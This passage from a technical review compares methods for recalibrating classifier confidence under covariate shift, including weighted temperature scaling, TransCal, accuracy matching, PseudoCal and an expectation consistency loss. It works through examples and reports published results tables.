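where $s_{y_i}(x_i; T)$ is the probability of the recorded label at temperature $T$. In the two-group example, the weighted log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.86, and a temperature of about 1.35 brings the confidence down from 0.92 to that value. The same weights fit any calibration method that minimises an average loss. Pampari and Ermon also use them in isotonic regression and in Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs.

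Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with exact weights. On synthetic points in a plane, weighted isotonic regression gave nearly the same probabilities as isotonic regression with target labels. They then took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and changed their proportions, for instance from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target. The ECE in the target was 12.4% with unweighted temperature scaling, 3.0% with weighted temperature scaling and 2.7% with target labels. They call this covariate shift, but it is label shift, because they changed the class frequencies and weighted each example by its class. The experiment still shows how well reweighting can work when the weights are right.

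With estimated weights the results are mixed. Office-Home is a collection of images in 65 classes and four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs), which gives twelve pairs of source and target. Pampari and Ermon trained their classifiers with CDAN, a domain adaptation method that trains the features against a discriminator. The average ECEs over the twelve pairs are:

| Correction | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
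|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Fitted to source labels | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Fitted to weighted source labels | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Fitted to target labels | 6.3% | 3.6% |

Weighting improved Platt scaling on eleven of the twelve pairs and tied on the other. It improved temperature scaling on only six and slightly raised the average calibration error. Platt scaling had more room to improve because fitting it on unweighted source labels had made calibration worse than no correction.

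Pampari and Ermon also added noise to exact weights and varied the size of the calibration set. With enough noise, weighted temperature scaling was worse than no correction, and with a very small calibration set it could be worse than the unweighted version. They suggest that one or both of these problems explain the weak results on some real data. They mention flattening the weights and capping the largest as ways to limit the effect of bad weights, but leave both for later work. They only normalise the weights, which does not affect the fitted temperature, because multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change which temperature minimises the weighted loss.

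### Allowing for errors in the weights

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) derive a bound on the target's calibration error that includes the errors in the weights, in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They measure calibration error as the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the label frequencies, summed over the classes. The average Brier score is this error plus a term that is never negative, so the target's Brier score is an upper bound on its calibration error.

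Write $B$ for the Brier score of one example, $w$ for its true weight and $\hat{w}$ for the estimate. By the importance-weighting identity,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[B] = \mathbb{E}_p[wB] = \mathbb{E}_p[\hat{w}B] + \mathbb{E}_p[(w - \hat{w})B].$$

We can compute $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat{w}B]$ from source data, but the other term contains the unknown true weight. Since a product $ab$ is never more than $(a^2 + b^2)/2$, that term is at most $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[B^2] + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[(w - \hat{w})^2]$. Park and colleagues then replace $B^2$ by $B$, which is valid as long as $B$ is at most 1, and obtain

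$$\text{target calibration error} \le \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\hat{w} + \tfrac12)\,B\bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(w - \hat{w})^2\bigr].$$

The last assumption is that no weight exceeds some limit $U$. The term with the weight errors is then at most $(1 + U)^4$ times the discriminator's excess squared error, which is its squared error in predicting an input's origin minus that of the best possible discriminator.

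The method minimises the two parts in turn. It trains a discriminator to have a low squared error and calibrates it with its own temperature, which addresses the weights' sensitivity to small errors in $g$. It then fits the classifier's temperature by minimising the Brier score on source data, with weights $\hat{w} + \tfrac12$. To limit the size of the weights, it also learns another feature layer that makes source and target hard to tell apart, and computes both the weights and the new confidence from that layer.

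The bound gives a reason for the procedure but guarantees little. With $U = 3$, as in the two-group example, the factor is 4⁴ = 256. An excess squared error of 0.01 then adds 2.56 to the bound, which is more than the Brier score's maximum of 2. The proof also assumes that the Brier score never exceeds 1. Allowing for its full range would change the weight from $\hat{w} + \tfrac12$ to $\hat{w} + 1$.

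Adding 0.5 to each weight mixes some of the unweighted source loss into the weighted loss, which pulls the fit back towards the source. In the two-group example, exact weights of 0.5 and 3 become 1 and 3.5. The fitted confidence is then 0.88 instead of 0.86, and the difference remains however much data is used.

Park and colleagues test the method on digits and on office objects. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, and the office objects come from Amazon's product pages or from photographs taken with a webcam or a DSLR camera. These are four of the average ECEs over ten runs:

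| Source → target | No correction | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.43% | 36.89% | 7.68% | 10.58% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.26% | 12.16% | 15.92% | 10.85% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 59.96% | 10.28% | 25.47% | 8.57% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.09% | 66.21% | 65.89% | 21.25% |

The full method beats plain temperature scaling in all four rows, but weights alone make calibration worse in two of them. For DSLR → Amazon, the weights change almost nothing, and nearly all the gain comes from the learned features. A version with those features but no weights had an ECE of 21.39%.

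The results also vary from run to run. For MNIST → SVHN, the full method's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.60 percentage points across runs with the same data and classifier. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to the discriminator. Most handwritten digits had weights near zero, so the temperature depended on a few examples whose weights changed greatly between runs.

### Minimising the calibration error directly

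A domain-adapted classifier usually needs recalibrating. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) compared classifiers trained only on source data with classifiers from several domain adaptation methods. On Office-Home, the methods that raised target accuracy also raised the ECE. The same happened on Office-31, the collection of office objects that Park and colleagues used, and on a shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches. If a classifier is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so both accuracy and ECE can rise only if confidence rises by more than accuracy.

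Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, fits a temperature to a domain-adapted classifier. It gets the weights from a logistic regression on the classifier's features. Unlike the other two methods, it minimises an estimate of the ECE on the target domain. Wang and colleagues prefer ECE to the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, and to the log loss, which can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities.

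The choice creates a difficulty, because the importance-weighting identity applies to losses that we can compute for one example at a time. ECE takes the absolute value of an average over a bin, so it is not such a loss. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write their objective as the expectation of a weight times an ECE. In the two-group example, the source ECE is zero at a confidence of 0.92, and multiplying zero by a weight leaves it at zero. Treating each prediction as a bin of its own does not help either. The weighted average gap between confidence and correctness is then lowest at a confidence of 1. The weights have to go inside each bin:

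$$\text{ECE}_w = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl|\, \sum_{i \in B_m} w_i\,(a_i - \hat{s}_i) \Bigr|,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{s}_i$ is its confidence. This gives |0.86 − 0.92| = 0.06 in the example, as it should.

### The exponent on the weights

TransCal replaces each weight $\hat{w}$ with $\hat{w}^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the weights unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ makes them all 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights of 0.5 and 3 in the two-group example become 0.71 and 1.73. The effective sample size rises from 500 to about 830, but the estimated accuracy, after dividing by the total weight, is 0.89 instead of the correct 0.86.

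Kimura and Hino trace these flattened weights to Shimodaira's paper and describe them as more robust but biased. Wang and colleagues, however, present the exponent as a way to reduce bias. They bound the bias by an expression that contains $(M + 1)^4$, where $M$ is the largest weight, and argue that a smaller $M$ means a smaller bias. But $M$ must be at least as large as the largest true weight, and flattening the estimates does not change the true weights. Flattening can only make correct estimates wrong, though it may bring badly wrong estimates closer to the truth if a few are far too large. One of the paper's reviewers similarly objected, in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020), that limiting the weights could add bias even if it reduced the overall error.

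TransCal's method for choosing $\lambda$ is harder to defend. It searches for the pair of $T$ and $\lambda$ that gives the lowest estimated ECE, so that no one has to set $\lambda$ by hand. But changing $\lambda$ also changes the estimate. In the two-group example, with the weights inside the bin, the estimate is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and a confidence of 0.86. It is also zero at $\lambda = 0$ and a confidence of 0.92, although the true ECE in the target is then 0.06. Every value of $\lambda$ in between has a temperature that brings the estimate to zero, so minimizing the estimate cannot single out the right $\lambda$. With many bins the minimum may be unique, but it only selects the $\lambda$ whose reweighted source data a single temperature fits best, and those data need not resemble the target.

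### The two control variates

TransCal also adjusts the estimate to reduce its variance. A control variate is a quantity whose true average we know in advance. When its average in the sample is off by chance, the size of that error shows how to correct a related estimate. If $u$ is the estimate, $t$ is the sample average of the control variate and $\tau$ is its true average, the corrected estimate is

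$$u^* = u - \frac{\text{Cov}(u, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}\,(t - \tau).$$

With this coefficient, the variance falls by a factor of $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $t$.

The first control variate is the weight, whose average over the source should be 1. Suppose 220 of the 1,000 source examples in the two-group case happen to be hard instead of 200. The average weight is then 1.05, and the weighted accuracy, without dividing by the total weight, is about 0.90. The coefficient here is 0.77, so the correction subtracts 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 and brings the estimate back to 0.86. Over repeated samples, the standard error falls from 3.0 to 1.7 percentage points, about as much as it does when dividing by the total weight.

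Flattened weights, however, do not average 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their average in the example is 0.91 regardless of sample size. The formula would correct for the 0.09 shortfall every time, as if it were sampling error.

The other control variate is whether a prediction on the source is correct. Its average is the source accuracy, which Wang and colleagues assume equals the model's average confidence. This holds for a classifier calibrated on the source, but people use temperature scaling because their classifiers are not calibrated. If the accuracy is 0.92 and the average confidence is 0.97, the correction contains a constant error of 0.05 times the coefficient. Calibrating the classifier on the source first would largely remove this error.

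### Results in 2020

Wang and colleagues report the mean ECE of classifiers trained with CDAN on nine pairs of source and target from Office-Home. Three columns of their main table seem to be out of place when compared with the appendix, so the means calculated from the appendix stand beside the published ones:

| Correction | Mean ECE, as published | Mean ECE, from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 26.8% |
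| Temperature scaling on source labels | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Park and colleagues | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| TransCal | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Temperature scaling on target labels | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. TransCal closes about a third of the gap between plain temperature scaling and calibration with target labels. Park and colleagues' method does worse than plain temperature scaling, although it did better on their own data. All the methods in this comparison used the adapted network's features.

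The absolute numbers depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. Pampari and Ermon also used CDAN on Office-Home, and their uncorrected ECE for the shift from art to clip art was 11.4%, whereas Wang and colleagues report 40.2%.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of TransCal to see what each contributed. Without the exponent, the published mean rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. Without the control variates it rose to 18.6%, which is worse than plain temperature scaling. The control variates therefore help in practice, but lower variance may not be the only reason, since they can also shift the estimate. On the shift from art to product pictures, with a different domain adaptation method, using both control variates in sequence gave the smallest spread between runs, 0.81 percentage points, but its mean ECE of 11.4% was higher than the 9.6% from using the weight alone.

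TransCal also improved calibration on text. On reviews of four kinds of Amazon product, the mean ECE over twelve shifts was 9.2% with temperature scaling, 5.9% with TransCal and 2.2% with target labels. All of these experiments test only the confidence in the predicted class. A NeurIPS reviewer objected to this and also argued that the comparison should include more flexible calibration methods, such as matrix scaling, with some protection against overfitting.

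Later methods have outperformed TransCal, and even in 2020 it could fail badly. On the shift from product pictures to clip art, it left the ECE of the CDAN classifier at 40.4%, compared with 42.1% with no correction and 32.9% with plain temperature scaling. With target labels, the ECE fell to 4.8%, so a suitable temperature existed, but weighting the source data did not produce it. Wang and colleagues expect poor results when the two settings remain far apart after domain adaptation, or when either dataset is too small to give accurate weights.

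## Recalibrating without importance weights

Reweighting breaks down when the source and target barely overlap, because a few source examples then decide the temperature.

Weights can also fail without becoming extreme. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, examined a domain-adapted classifier on Office-Home's shift from art to clip art and sorted the labelled source images into fifths by similarity to the target. Accuracy was about the same in every fifth, so weighting the target-like images more heavily could hardly change the estimated accuracy. But the classifier was much less accurate on the clip art. Correct weights would have revealed the drop if covariate shift held and the source covered the target, so at least one of these conditions failed.

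In such cases something else has to stand in for the missing target labels.

### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

The simplest substitute for importance weights is a single number, an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the target. Suppose the mean confidence on unlabelled target inputs is 0.85 and the estimated accuracy is 0.70. Mean confidence falls as the temperature $T$ rises, so exactly one value of $T$ brings it to 0.70. For a two-class classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.85, that value is about 2.05.

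Any error in the estimate passes straight into the confidence. If the true accuracy is 0.62, the corrected confidence is still too high by 0.08 on average. Write $a$ for the true accuracy and $\hat a$ for the estimate, which is also the mean confidence after matching. The average of the absolute gaps in the bins is never smaller than the overall gap, so

$$\text{ECE} \ge |a - \hat a|.$$

A perfect estimate does not guarantee a low ECE either, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others.

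Penso's method therefore matches confidence bin by bin. It sorts the labelled source inputs by confidence into $M$ bins of equal size and computes the accuracy $A_m$ in each. It sorts the target inputs in the same way and assumes that accuracy has changed by the same factor in every bin. If $A$ is the overall source accuracy and $C_m(T)$ is the target's mean confidence in bin $m$ at temperature $T$, the method searches a grid of temperatures for

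$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl|\, A_m\,\frac{\hat a}{A} - C_m(T) \Bigr|.$$

With a source accuracy of 0.90 and an estimated target accuracy of 0.63, the factor is 0.7. A bin with a source accuracy of 0.99 then has an estimated target accuracy of 0.69, and a bin at 0.80 has 0.56. Using the same factor for every bin is a strong assumption. If the shift barely reduced the accuracy of the most confident predictions, the method would make them underconfident. Penso supports the assumption with the bin accuracies for one shift, from clip art to product pictures.

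### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average thresholded confidence is the easiest estimator to compute. It uses a threshold set so that the share of source inputs with lower confidence equals the source error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of source inputs, and 10% of all source inputs have a confidence below 0.55, the threshold is 0.55. If 30% of target inputs fall below 0.55, the estimated target accuracy is 70%.

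Another estimator uses the way accuracy falls as images change. Penso makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source set by cropping, flipping, blurring and similar operations. The labels carry over, so the accuracy on each copy is known. Penso then fits a straight line relating each copy's accuracy to its distance from the original set, and uses that line to estimate the target's accuracy from its distance.

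The projection norm method instead trains a new network on the classifier's predictions for the target inputs. The further the new network's parameters are from the classifier's, the higher the estimated error.

The table shows how far each estimate was from the true accuracy, and the calibration error after Penso's correction. VisDA shifts from computer-generated to real images in 12 classes, and DomainNet covers six image styles. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over three domain adaptation methods. The calibration error is an ECE with equal-sized bins.

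| Source of the accuracy | Office-Home: accuracy error | Office-Home: ECE | VisDA: accuracy error | VisDA: ECE | DomainNet: accuracy error | DomainNet: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 3.31 | 8.67 | 4.96 | 7.84 | 3.10 | 7.18 |
| Thresholded confidence | 5.05 | 10.12 | 3.48 | 5.68 | 4.25 | 8.01 |
| Projection norm | 6.26 | 11.55 | 6.30 | 10.20 | 5.91 | 8.63 |
| True target accuracy | 0 | 6.24 | 0 | 2.27 | 0 | 5.78 |
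| No correction | – | 28.44 | – | 31.63 | – | 16.74 |

On each collection, a more accurate estimate gave better calibration. Labelling 100 target inputs would give a similarly precise estimate with fewer assumptions. When the true accuracy is 0.70, the accuracy measured on those inputs is typically off by about 3.7 points.

With altered copies as the estimator, the method also did much better than reweighting. Over nine Office-Home shifts with a variant of CDAN, its average ECE was 7.9%, compared with 16.7% for temperature scaling on source labels, 22.1% for TransCal and 24.4% for Park and colleagues' weighted method. Calibrating with target labels gave 5.2%. TransCal's average temperature was 1.57, while the temperature fitted to the target labels was 2.86. TransCal had beaten plain temperature scaling on the same collection in its original experiments, so the ranking of these methods depends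 on the classifier and the set-up. Penso claims an improvement on all tasks, but there are exceptions, such as the shift from product pictures to ordinary photographs, where Park and colleagues' method had an ECE of 6.3% and Penso's had 10.5%.

### The graph-network correction

Bahi's method for graph networks, STAC, also matches the mean confidence to an estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy in two ways and uses the lower result. The first estimate is thresholded confidence. The second comes from running the network six to ten times on slightly altered features and links, and treating the average rate of disagreement between runs as the error rate. STAC then sets one temperature for the whole graph. It needs only the trained network and the stored threshold from the source.

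In a simulation where the target accuracy was 0.61, STAC cut the ECE from 20.3% to 10.0%. A temperature fitted to source labels reached 19.1%, and one fitted to target labels 2.4%. On five real graphs with noise added to the features, STAC was worse than no correction every time:

| Graph | No correction | Source labels | STAC | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
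| amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% |
| tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

On amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true value was 0.38. By the inequality above, the ECE must be at least 43%, and the measured value was 43.2%. STAC uses the lower of its two estimates, so both must have been at least 0.43 too high.

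The two can fail together when a network makes the same confident mistake on every run. Bahi adds that the estimators were developed for images and text, where each prediction depends on a single input. In a graph, a shift in one item's features also affects the predictions for its neighbours.

### Perturbed calibration sets

A developer can also calibrate directly on altered copies of the labelled source data. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a separate family of methods, which perturb the source data to imitate a general target. These methods add noise, blur or other changes at several strengths, keep the original labels, and fit a temperature to the result. The source labels stand in for the target labels, and no target inputs are needed, so a developer can calibrate the classifier before knowing where people will use it.

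The mix of alterations is a guess about the target. Suppose a classifier always has confidence 0.90, and its accuracy is 0.90 on clean images, 0.80 with mild blur and 0.60 with strong blur. Recalibrating on an equal mix of the three gives a confidence of 0.77, which is 0.13 too low if the target images are clean and 0.17 too high if they are strongly blurred. The target may also differ in a way the alterations don't cover, for example if it consists of sketches and the alterations only blur photographs.

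### PseudoCal

PseudoCal uses only unlabelled target inputs and the classifier's outputs. Hu and colleagues split the log loss that temperature scaling minimises into a part from correct predictions and a part from wrong ones. Correct predictions lower the temperature that minimises the loss, and wrong ones raise it. Two datasets with the same pattern of right and wrong predictions should therefore need about the same temperature, even if their images differ. Hu and colleagues try to build a labelled dataset that has the same pattern as the target data.

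The classifier's own predictions cannot serve as the labels, because every prediction would then count as correct and the fitted temperature would fall towards zero. PseudoCal gets round this with mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel:

1. Run the classifier on the target images and record the predicted classes.
2. Pair images with different predictions and blend each pair in fixed proportions, for example 65% of one and 35% of the other.
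3. Label each blend with the class predicted for the image that makes up the larger part.
4. Run the classifier on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels.

A blend counts as a mistake when the added image changes the prediction. Hu and colleagues expect such changes to match real mistakes because of the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs of one class lie close together and that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. Under this assumption, an image far from any boundary is usually classified correctly and keeps the same prediction after blending. Both are less likely for an image near a boundary.

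The share of such mistakes also depends on the blend's proportions. If the larger part is 99% of the image, almost no predictions change. When it is near 50%, the two images have almost equal influence, so the label will often be wrong. The unlabelled images cannot be used to determine which proportion reproduces the target's true error rate.

Confident, consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. If a classifier mistakes nearly every 7 in a set of house numbers for a 1, and these images lie far from the decision boundary, it will still predict "1" for most of their blends. PseudoCal counts those predictions as correct, so it fits a temperature that is too low.

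Hu and colleagues designed PseudoCal for classifiers that domain adaptation has already fitted to the target's structure. They tested it with ten adaptation methods on five image datasets and on labelling street scenes, and found large improvements in calibration, even for a classifier with a target accuracy of only 30%.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) includes four experiments on semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier labels unlabelled data and a final classifier trains on both those labels and the real ones. Adding the predicted labels improved calibration in two experiments and worsened it in the other two. Using mixup in the final training step improved calibration in all four. Mixup can therefore offset some of the harm from imperfect predicted labels, though these experiments concern training, not the choice of a temperature.

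### Distributionally robust learning

A more cautious approach, distributionally robust learning, assumes the worst about the missing labels. It considers every relationship between inputs and labels that agrees with chosen statistics of the source data, and trains the classifier to minimise its loss on the target under the least favourable of these relationships. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to calibration.

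With the log loss, the standard solution divides the logits for each input by that input's importance weight, $w(x)$:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/w(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/w(x)}}.$$

Each input thus has its own temperature. With logits (2, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.98 at a weight of 0.5, 0.88 at a weight of 1, and 0.66 at a weight of 3. As an input's probability in the source approaches zero, its weight goes to infinity and the class probabilities become equal, which is a reasonable default when the source labels carry no information about that input.

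The 2023 method still uses weights, and Dong and colleagues count it as a form of importance weighting. But a huge weight only lowers the confidence for the input concerned, whereas in weighted temperature scaling it lets one source example dominate the fit for all inputs. However, the classifier has to be trained in this form from the start, and it will be underconfident wherever it generalises well beyond the source data.

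### The expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues train the classifier so that inputs with the same score have the same label frequencies in the source and the target. The target frequencies are unknown, so the method uses estimates from an additional output layer, or head, instead.

The head takes the same features as the classifier's final layer and learns to estimate $P(Y|X)$ from source labels while the layers below stay fixed. For top-label calibration, it estimates the probability that the classifier's prediction is right. Dong and colleagues then calibrate the head on the source data.

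The loss compares the head's average output in the two settings. Sort the source and target inputs into $B$ bins by the classifier's confidence. Let $h_j^s$ and $h_j^t$ be the head's average output over the source and target inputs in bin $j$, and let $v_j$ be the share of target inputs in that bin. The expectation consistency loss is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{B} v_j\, \bigl| h_j^s - h_j^t \bigr|.$$

In an example with two bins, the first holds 60% of the target inputs, with averages of 0.80 in the source and 0.70 in the target. The second holds 40%, with averages of 0.55 and 0.53. The loss is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary log loss on source labels, using a multiplier to keep the two at a similar size. The log loss keeps the classifier accurate and roughly calibrated on the source, and the new loss is supposed to carry that calibration over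 to the target.

The versions of the method for class-wise and canonical calibration use the head's estimates for every class. Dong and colleagues know of no earlier method for either kind of calibration under covariate shift.

If each input belonged to only one bin, the loss would change abruptly when an input moved to another bin, and training would have no useful gradient. Each input therefore belongs partly to every bin, and mostly to those with centres close to the model's confidence on that input.

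The other obstacle is that networks train on small batches, here of 100 inputs. Suppose a bin contains ten source and ten target inputs from identical distributions, and the head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2. The two means then differ by about 0.07 on average, by chance. The absolute value turns these chance differences into a positive loss in every batch, and training acts to reduce them.

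Dong and colleagues deal with this by giving each bin two auxiliary values, $u_j^s$ and $u_j^t$, which approximate the averages over the whole dataset. With $\omega_{ij}$ for the degree to which input $i$ belongs to bin $j$, and $h_i$ for the head's output, the new loss is

$$\sum_{j} \Bigl[\, v_j\,|u_j^s - u_j^t| + \sum_{i \in \text{source}} \omega_{ij}\,(u_j^s - h_i)^2 + \sum_{i \in \text{target}} \omega_{ij}\,(u_j^t - h_i)^2 \Bigr].$$

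The squared terms keep the auxiliary values close to the head's outputs, and the absolute difference draws the two values together. Dong and colleagues prove that small batches then give the right gradient on average if the auxiliary values do not depend on the current batch. But their published algorithm recalculates the values from the current batch before using them, so the proof does not strictly cover it. In practice the scheme makes little difference. It gave a lower ECE than the direct calculation in five of six comparisons, but the largest gap was 0.39 percentage points.

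They also show that estimating the loss to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the same order as for ECE. If $n$ inputs are spread evenly over the $B$ bins, each bin holds $n/B$ of them, and the random error of its average is of order $\sqrt{B/n}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = B/\varepsilon^2$. For 15 bins and an error of 0.05, that is 6,000 inputs from each setting, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

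### Whether the head is right on the target

The sample size result treats the head's outputs as the true values of $P(Y|X)$. It covers the random error from having few inputs in a bin and has no term for a head that is wrong. To see what is missing, compare the classifier's score with the true label frequency in the target. At any score,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap in target} \;\le\;& \text{gap in source} + |h^s - h^t| \\
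&+ \text{head's average error in source} + \text{head's average error in target}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are enough to measure the first three terms on the right, but the last term needs target labels. Suppose the head's average output at score 0.8 is 0.80 in both the source and the target, but the true frequency in the target is 0.60. The loss is then zero even though the classifier is overconfident by 0.20 in the target.

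Covariate shift gives some reason to trust the head within the range of the source data. $P(Y|X)$ is the same in source and target, so a head that has learned it in that range is also right about target inputs there. But the head has few examples to learn from where inputs are rare in the source and common in the target. These inputs have large importance weights, so the shortage of data that makes the weights unstable also affects the head.

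Outside that range, the head has to extrapolate. It will probably share many of the classifier's mistakes, because it uses the same features and learns from the same labels, and Dong and colleagues give it the same structure as the classifier's final layer. Calibrating the head on the source does not help much, since its calibration can fail under a shift just as the classifier's can.

If the head were right about every target input, its outputs would already be calibrated on the target, and one could report them directly. The loss can be low without this accuracy, because errors that cancel within a bin don't increase it. But this weaker requirement also makes it easy for an inaccurate head to achieve a low loss. A head that gave every input the same output would bring the loss to zero whatever the labels were. Training can also change the features the head receives, so it can make the head's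 outputs more alike in the two settings without making them more accurate.

In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, some target points do fall outside the source's range. Source points fill a square evenly, and target points fill a square of the same size moved diagonally, so 36% of the target square lies outside the source square. Their method still had the lowest calibration error of those compared. But extrapolating is much easier here than for photographs, because there are only two input features and the boundary between the classes is simple.

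### Measured results

For the main experiments, Dong and colleagues use one group of images as the target and the remaining groups in the same collection as the source. The digits come from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, and PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. These are some of the ECEs, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Target and network | No correction | TransCal | Robust learning | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Target labels |
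|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits, ResNet20 | 9.14 | 8.36 | 7.99 | 5.01 | 5.25 | 2.23 |
| SVHN digits, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.03 |
| SVHN digits, DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 72.9 | 42.0 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.86 |
| PACS photographs, ResNet50 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 9.02 | 7.33 | 6.87 | 3.84 |
| PACS cartoons, Wide-ResNet50 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 8.36 | 16.24 | 7.61 | 2.73 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.47 |

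The expectation consistency loss had a lower ECE than PseudoCal in 23 of 24 combinations of target and network, but the two were within one percentage point of each other in 15 of the 24. The clearest differences are on SVHN, where PseudoCal left ECEs of 48% to 65%. The networks misclassify most SVHN images, often with high confidence, and in that situation PseudoCal counts mistakes as correct predictions. Robust learning did far better than PseudoCal on SVHN but worse on the ImageNet sketches.

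The comparison probably puts PseudoCal at a disadvantage, because the uncorrected networks had trained only on source labels and had not adapted to the target. The expectation consistency loss also changes the network itself, not just its confidence. Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +2.1 points.

The class-wise calibration error on SVHN with LeNet-5 fell from 15.8% to 5.88%, compared with 12.7% for PseudoCal. The canonical calibration error on the ImageNet sketches with ViT-L was 4.84%, compared with 5.28% for PseudoCal.

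With the expectation consistency loss, ECE on SVHN is still high, between 21% and 38%. The head learned from handwritten digits and may misclassify many photographs of house numbers, which could explain the error, but Dong and colleagues do not report its accuracy on SVHN. They also do not compare the loss with accuracy matching on the same classifiers, so it is unclear which works better. All these experiments score each image against a single recorded label.

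### Choosing a method

Practical limits often determine which method can be used. If a hospital cannot share its images, any method that needs source data at the clinic is ruled out, and if a supplier provides only a classifier's outputs, so is retraining. Most of the failures below cannot be detected without target labels, so the last column often relies on a spot check of a hundred or so labelled target inputs.

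| Method | Data needed | Access to the model | Main failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matching, including STAC | Unlabelled target inputs, and labelled source inputs or a stored threshold | Outputs; some estimators also need features or retraining | The accuracy estimate is wrong | Different estimators disagree, or the spot check gives another accuracy |
| Perturbed calibration set | Labelled source inputs | Outputs | The alterations are milder, harsher or of another kind than the real shift | Target inputs lie further from the source, in the network's features, than any altered copy |
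| PseudoCal | Unlabelled target inputs | Outputs | Confident, consistent mistakes count as correct | Few blends change the prediction, but the spot check finds many errors |
| Distributionally robust learning | Labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs | Full training | Weights are wrong, or the classifier is too cautious far from the source | Many target inputs get nearly equal probabilities, although the spot check finds the predictions right |
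| Expectation consistency loss | Labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs | Full training | The head is wrong on target inputs | The loss is near zero, but the head's average output differs from the accuracy in the spot check |

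## Where one correct label is assumed

Tao and colleagues claim that work on calibration under covariate shift assumes one correct label, and they call this work "orthogonal" to label ambiguity. They cite two examples, the weighted method of Park and colleagues and TransCal. Dogah (2026) makes a broader claim in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, that the theoretical case for temperature scaling rests on labels being "one-hot and deterministic". In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) find the same assumption in the standard definition of calibration, so every method that uses that definition would share it.

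The criticism that methods for calibration under covariate shift assume one correct label is mostly right about the datasets they are used with, which usually store a single label per input. It is mostly wrong about the methods' derivations, which usually remain valid when an input has no single correct label.

### Random labels in the mathematics

Baan and colleagues argue that because the definition of top-label calibration treats every prediction as either right or wrong, the distribution of labels for each input must be deterministic. That conclusion does not follow. A forecast of rain turns out right or wrong by evening, even though the morning's weather map did not determine whether it would rain. The earliest work on calibration came from meteorology, as Park and colleagues note, and weather forecasters have always dealt with such outcomes.

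The standard definition of calibration does not require a unique correct label, though Tao and colleagues also claim that it does. They unintentionally show this when they define calibration for ambiguous inputs, because they change the standard equation only by replacing $Y$ with a label drawn from the annotator distribution $\pi(y|x)$.

Baan and colleagues propose a reasonable test for any definition of calibration: a classifier that gives every input its exact annotator distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. With drawn labels, such a classifier passes even the canonical version. Every input that receives the list of probabilities $s$ has $\pi(k|x) = s_k$, so

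$$P(Y = k \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(k \mid X) \mid S = s\bigr] = s_k.$$

It fails if the voted label takes the place of $Y$, and Baan and colleagues make that substitution when they write out the definition.

The covariate shift condition also allows random labels. Park and colleagues call $p(y|x)$ the "labeling distribution". Pampari and Ermon introduce calibration with the example of a model that gives patients with a certain profile a 70% chance of diabetes. Pampari and Ermon expect about 70 of 100 similar patients to have the disease, so patients with nearly the same input have different labels.

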